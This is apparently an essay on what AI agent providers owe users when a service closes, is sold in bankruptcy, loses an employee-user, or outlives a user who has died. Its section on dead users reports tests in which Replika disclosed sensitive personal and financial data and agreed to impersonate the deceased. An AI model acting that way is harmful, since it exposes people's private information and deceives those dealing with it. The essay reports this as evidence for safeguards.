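The home seller chose when to leave, so she had time to export her records, check them and then ask for erasure. Other users can't choose the timing, because their provider runs out of money or finds a buyer, their employer gives the agent to somebody else, or they die. They may have only days to act, and many will never read the notice, so the defaults matter at least as much as the rights they could have used.

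### How much notice closing services give

Mem is a note-taking service with an agent that learns from what its users save. Moody (2026) announced in *Mem is shutting down* on November 16 that the service would close on January 15, 2027, giving users 60 days and help moving their notes. The companion app Dot gave its users a month in 2025. They could save their chat logs, and the founders wanted them to have "some time to say goodbye" (Wilkins, *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy*).

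Others have had less time. *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App* (Chen, 2026) reported on October 31, 2026, that Ollie, an assistant for families, would close on November 6. Its provider planned to text users export instructions and refund subscribers for unused months.

Two much larger Chinese apps withdrew their customizable agents in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*, South China Morning Post). On July 4, Alibaba told Qwen users that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on July 10. After that, users couldn't open the agents' settings or their old conversations. ByteDance gave Doubao users 12 days' notice and kept their old conversations available until October 15.

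Six days is too short. A European company has a month to answer an access request, so a provider could close before its answer was due. Sixty days would leave time to make a request, check the file and ask again if something was missing. A company that has run out of money may be unable to run its agents for that long, but keeping a download page open costs much less than running a model. Doubao's arrangement, which turns the agents off quickly but keeps the archive open for three months, is a reasonable pattern for a closure at short notice.

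Before the provider's engineers leave, it should also list each user's unfinished tasks and revoke the agent's access keys, because afterward there may be nobody to do either.

The notice should also give a deletion date. News reports disagree about what ByteDance would do with Doubao users' data. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that ByteDance would permanently delete all the related data on October 15. The South China Morning Post reports that users could no longer view or recover the data in the app after that date, and that ByteDance would handle it under its privacy policy. Under the second account, the company could keep a copy.

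### What China requires at termination

Both apps acted just as China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect. Five government agencies issued the rules, effective July 15 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction.

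Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the Chinese rules article by article. A provider that ends its service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. While the service runs, users must be able to copy and delete their chat history. The provider needs a user's explicit consent to give that history to a third party, unless another law allows it.

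The rules set no minimum notice period and don't require a provider to keep a character available or help move it. Qwen disabled its humanlike agents five days before the rules took effect, so the new duty to let users copy their chats didn't yet apply. The fine for a serious violation is usually at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which is trivial for a company of Alibaba's size. The rules also exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so they wouldn't cover an agent that only compared mortgages.

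### How people experience the end

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied what people write when a relationship with a chatbot ends or changes abruptly. They collected 307,717 readable posts from five Reddit forums, about 97% of them from the forums for Character.AI and Replika, two companion apps. They used a language model to pick out 86,551 posts that seemed relevant, then read about 800 posts themselves, in rounds, until two in a row added nothing new to their categories.

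The 86,551 figure probably overstates how often people discuss endings. The researchers coded a random sample of 500 posts themselves and found 50 relevant ones, which would imply about 31,000 in the whole collection. The model flagged 68 posts in the same sample, 27 of them wrongly. The main findings don't depend on the 86,551 figure, because they come from the posts that people read.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that ran it. They blamed the company for damaging it, and some tried to move its "essence" to another service using old chat logs and character descriptions. Users who gave the companion a human name and wrote about it as a partner or friend tended to describe more intense grief.

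People's responses depended partly on whether they thought the loss was permanent. Those who thought it could be reversed often kept trying to repair the companion. One person kept loading archived conversations into new chats, knowing it would fail again, and called this an addiction. People who had ended the relationship themselves more often wrote as if it was over, even when the decision had hurt.

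The study can't show that choosing to leave caused people to cope better, since those who chose to leave may already have been more ready to. It also draws on forums for enthusiasts, where people who deleted the app without much distress had little reason to post. It gives good evidence that some people suffer badly, but no reliable estimate of how many.

### Whether a provider owes continuity

Some users and researchers think notice and a data file are not enough. *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (Sixth Tone, 2026) describes Li, a 24-year-old student who had talked to a Doubao character for more than five hours a day. Li understood the commercial and legal reasons for the closure but felt that its bluntness disregarded users' rights and emotional investment. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, wants platforms to give users ways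 to mourn, save memories and move their characters.

The essay *Loving Something Unsupervised*, by evilrobot, argues that the loss is real whatever the machine is, because the attachment exists in the person. It adds that only the company can decide when the relationship ends. This is a fair complaint against a company that sold companionship and profited when people became attached.

A duty of continuity would still be a mistake. A bankrupt company can't run a service indefinitely, and a healthy one should be able to withdraw a product that harms people. Continuity may not give users what they want, either. Doubao let users move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, but the two apps' servers aren't connected, and users doubted that the characters would be the same. One woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with an agent modeled on her ex-boyfriend. She moved it to Maoxiang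 and also paid for a new version on a third platform, but it never felt the same. She said the original had already made her cling to the past.

Exports have a similar drawback, since an archive that helps someone keep their memories can also encourage them to try endlessly to repair what they lost. That doesn't justify withholding it, because adults can decide what to do with their own conversations. A company that withheld them for users' own good would also be withholding evidence of its conduct.

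A considerate ending is a more modest demand, and much of it takes little effort. The provider should give one closing date, keep to it, and say whether the service might return. Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and sketch screens in which the companion proposes an ending, reviews what the user has learned and takes part in a farewell ritual. These may help some people, but a farewell from software could also strengthen the illusion that someone is leaving, or become an advertisement for a replacement. The farewell should be optional, and people who used the agent mostly to pay bills will care more about how their next bills get paid.

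### The sale of 23andMe

If a buyer takes over the provider, the records may survive even though the user's relationship with the old company has ended. The closest large precedent is 23andMe, which sold DNA tests by mail and held genetic data on more than 10 million people when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a $256 million bid. After another round of bidding, TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. It bought nearly the whole business, including the genetic data. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale in June 2025, and it closed in July.

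More than two dozen states had sued, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's express consent to sell genetic data. Neil Richards, a law professor and the court's consumer privacy ombudsman, also favored asking for consent. The judge allowed the sale without it. The company's privacy policy had warned customers that their data might pass to a new owner, and TTAM had agreed to follow that policy.

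TTAM also promised to let customers delete their data and withdraw from research at any time, to email them before the sale closed, and to set up a privacy advisory board. It would pass the genetic data to a later owner only if that owner accepted similar privacy terms.

23andMe's interim chief executive told Congress that by June 10, about 1.9 million customers, roughly 15%, had asked the company to delete their data. The requests followed months of news coverage and public advice from state attorneys general to delete it. Some of the other 85% surely wanted to stay, but others had probably missed the news or forgotten they had an account. Fewer people would probably respond to news about a lesser-known assistant, so a right to opt out would protect only a small share of its users.

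### When a privacy promise binds a buyer

What a former user is owed after a sale depends first on what the buyer buys. If it buys the company's shares, the same company still holds the data, and its contracts with users continue. If it buys only the assets, it usually takes on the obligations it agrees to, plus any that the law or a court imposes.

American regulators have long argued that a promise about data should survive either kind of sale. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, the FTC told both companies that WhatsApp had to keep honoring its privacy promises, and that they would need users' express consent before using already collected data in ways that materially broke those promises. This protects users only if the original promise was strong, and many privacy policies allow the company to transfer data in a sale, as 23andMe's did.

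Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code adds a check. If a company's policy forbids the transfer of personal information, the company can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court appoints an ombudsman and finds that no one has shown the sale would break other laws. But the Code defines personal information mainly as names, contact details, and identifying or payment numbers, so on its face it protects the home seller's phone number better than her $400,000 minimum.

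In Europe, a buyer that decides how to use the data becomes a controller, regardless of the sale contract. It needs its own legal basis, must tell people that it has their data, and must answer their requests for access and erasure. It also can't use the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A company that bought an agent's memory store to target house sellers with cash offers would have trouble showing that its purpose was compatible.

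### Limitless and Character.AI

Limitless made a wearable pendant that recorded its owner's conversations so that an AI system could search and summarize them. Meta bought the company in December 2025. Siroker (2025), in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, told existing customers that support would continue through 2026 and that they would no longer pay for a subscription. To keep using the pendant, they had to accept a new privacy policy and new terms. Anyone could export or delete their data.

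Customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil and several other places lost the service on December 5. They had until December 19 to download their records, after which Limitless would permanently delete their accounts. Two weeks is short, but customers who did nothing would at least have their records deleted. Siroker promised everyone else that their data would "remain safe" whether or not they kept using the pendant, but gave no date for deleting the records of people who never replied. A customer in Chicago who had stopped using the pendant was therefore worse protected than one in Paris.

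Character.AI is now the closest AI parallel to 23andMe. Its maker, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the fall of 2026, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Pritchard's *Character.AI's Bankruptcy Sale Covers 21 Million Accounts' Chats* (December 2, 2026) describes a proposal to sell chats from 21 million US accounts for $10 million.

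That is about 48 cents an account. Many users would probably pay more than that to have their chats deleted, but they have no practical way to bid. In the 23andMe sale, TTAM needed its customers' trust to keep selling tests. If the buyer in this proposal wants the chats without the service, it has much less reason to care what the people who wrote them think.

Requiring users' consent before the transfer is the better rule for an agent's memories. People who want the service to continue can accept the new owner when they next log in, and the old provider can delete everyone else's memories after an export period. The bankrupt company's creditors would receive less money, but users shared their secrets to get help from an agent and never agreed to let them be used as collateral for the company's debts.

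### When a worker leaves the agent behind

An agent at work may act for two principals on the same day. It acts for the employer when an employee tells it to draft a supplier contract, but it acts for the employee when she asks how to tell her manager that she is pregnant, even though the company pays for the account. The employer's control of the settings doesn't determine to whom the agent owes confidentiality in each conversation.

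An employer that forbids private use may still have to respect an employee's privacy. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had banned personal use, then read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. It hadn't properly warned him how closely it would monitor what he wrote. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, and held that an employer's instructions can't eliminate private social life at work.

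The employer can keep its contracts and other business records, along with lessons such as "this supplier usually drops its price by 5% in December," because they concern the business. An entry saying that the employee answers email at midnight, or gives in when a colleague raises his voice, describes her. Her successor doesn't need it, and a manager could use it against her in a dispute over severance. The company should offer her a copy of the question about her pregnancy, then delete it from its systems.

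Email offers a useful precedent. In 2020, Belgium's data-protection authority fined a company €15,000 for keeping a former managing director's email addresses active long after he left. It recommended setting an automatic reply for about a month, or up to three months in some cases, and then closing the mailbox. An employer could treat a personalized agent the same way, allowing a short handover and then giving the successor a new agent that has only the business records.

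Some people want to keep the worker's manner as well. In the spring of 2026, an open-source project called Colleague Skill spread quickly in China. It turns a coworker's messages and work documents into instructions for an agent that imitates how that person works and writes. Its creator described it as a stunt, but it provoked a strong reaction among workers whose employers were asking them to document their jobs for AI. Another developer soon released a tool that removes the useful detail from such files but leaves them looking complete.

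Owning the documents an employee wrote doesn't entitle an employer to imitate her however it likes. A procedure for closing the monthly accounts is part of the job, but her jokes, her tone and her way of calming an angry client are harder to separate from her. An agent should reproduce them only with her specific consent, given after she has left and can refuse without risking her job. It should never send messages in her name, since clients might reasonably believe that she still works there.

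### When the user dies

The GDPR leaves out the dead, and *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) finds similar gaps in other privacy and AI laws. It proposes that providers delete a person's data and its influence on models after death or long inactivity, let heirs the person chose control the data, and limit later uses to purposes the person agreed to. The first two proposals can conflict, because an heir may want to keep conversations that the dead person would have wanted deleted.

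Most American states have adopted a version of a model law on digital assets that ranks a dead user's instructions. A choice made through the provider's online tool comes first, then a will, then the terms of service. Without the user's consent, an executor can usually get a list of the user's electronic communications but not their contents. Other digital files are easier to get.

Nobody has settled whether chats with an AI count as protected communications under the model law. The law takes that category from the Stored Communications Act, and in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, an executor might be able to read all of a user's chats unless the user had objected.

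The agent is poorly suited to handling such requests. In preliminary tests by van Kempen and colleagues, ChatGPT referred the requests to OpenAI and declined to impersonate the dead user, but it also indicated that someone with access to the account could delete chats without proof of a death. Replika disclosed sensitive personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the user. The tests covered only two products, but they are a good reason to stop the agent as soon as the provider has confirmed a death and have staff handle the rest.

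A provider can give an executor the financial records and unfinished tasks without releasing two years of private conversation. It should ask users while they are alive who may have the rest, and treat no answer as a refusal.

The law requires only some of what follows and sets few of the time periods. The defaults are designed for someone who never reads the notice.

| Event | Notice | Choice offered | Default if the person does not answer |
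|---|---|---|---|
| The service closes | 60 days, or immediate notice with downloads open for 60 days | Export, move to another service, or delete early | The provider revokes the access keys when the agent stops and deletes the data when downloads end |
| Another company buys the provider | 30 days before the data moves | Accept the new owner's terms, export, or delete | The data stays out of the buyer's use, and the provider deletes it after 60 days |
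| A bankrupt provider proposes to sell its data | When it proposes the sale, and again if the court approves | Consent, object, export, or delete | The provider deletes the data before the transfer |
| An employee leaves | Before the last working day | Copy private material and mark it for deletion | The employer keeps business records and deletes private remarks and personal habits within a month |
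| The user dies | To the person the user named, or to the executor | Obtain financial records and unfinished tasks, plus conversations if the user allowed it | The provider stops the agent at once and deletes the conversations after a year |
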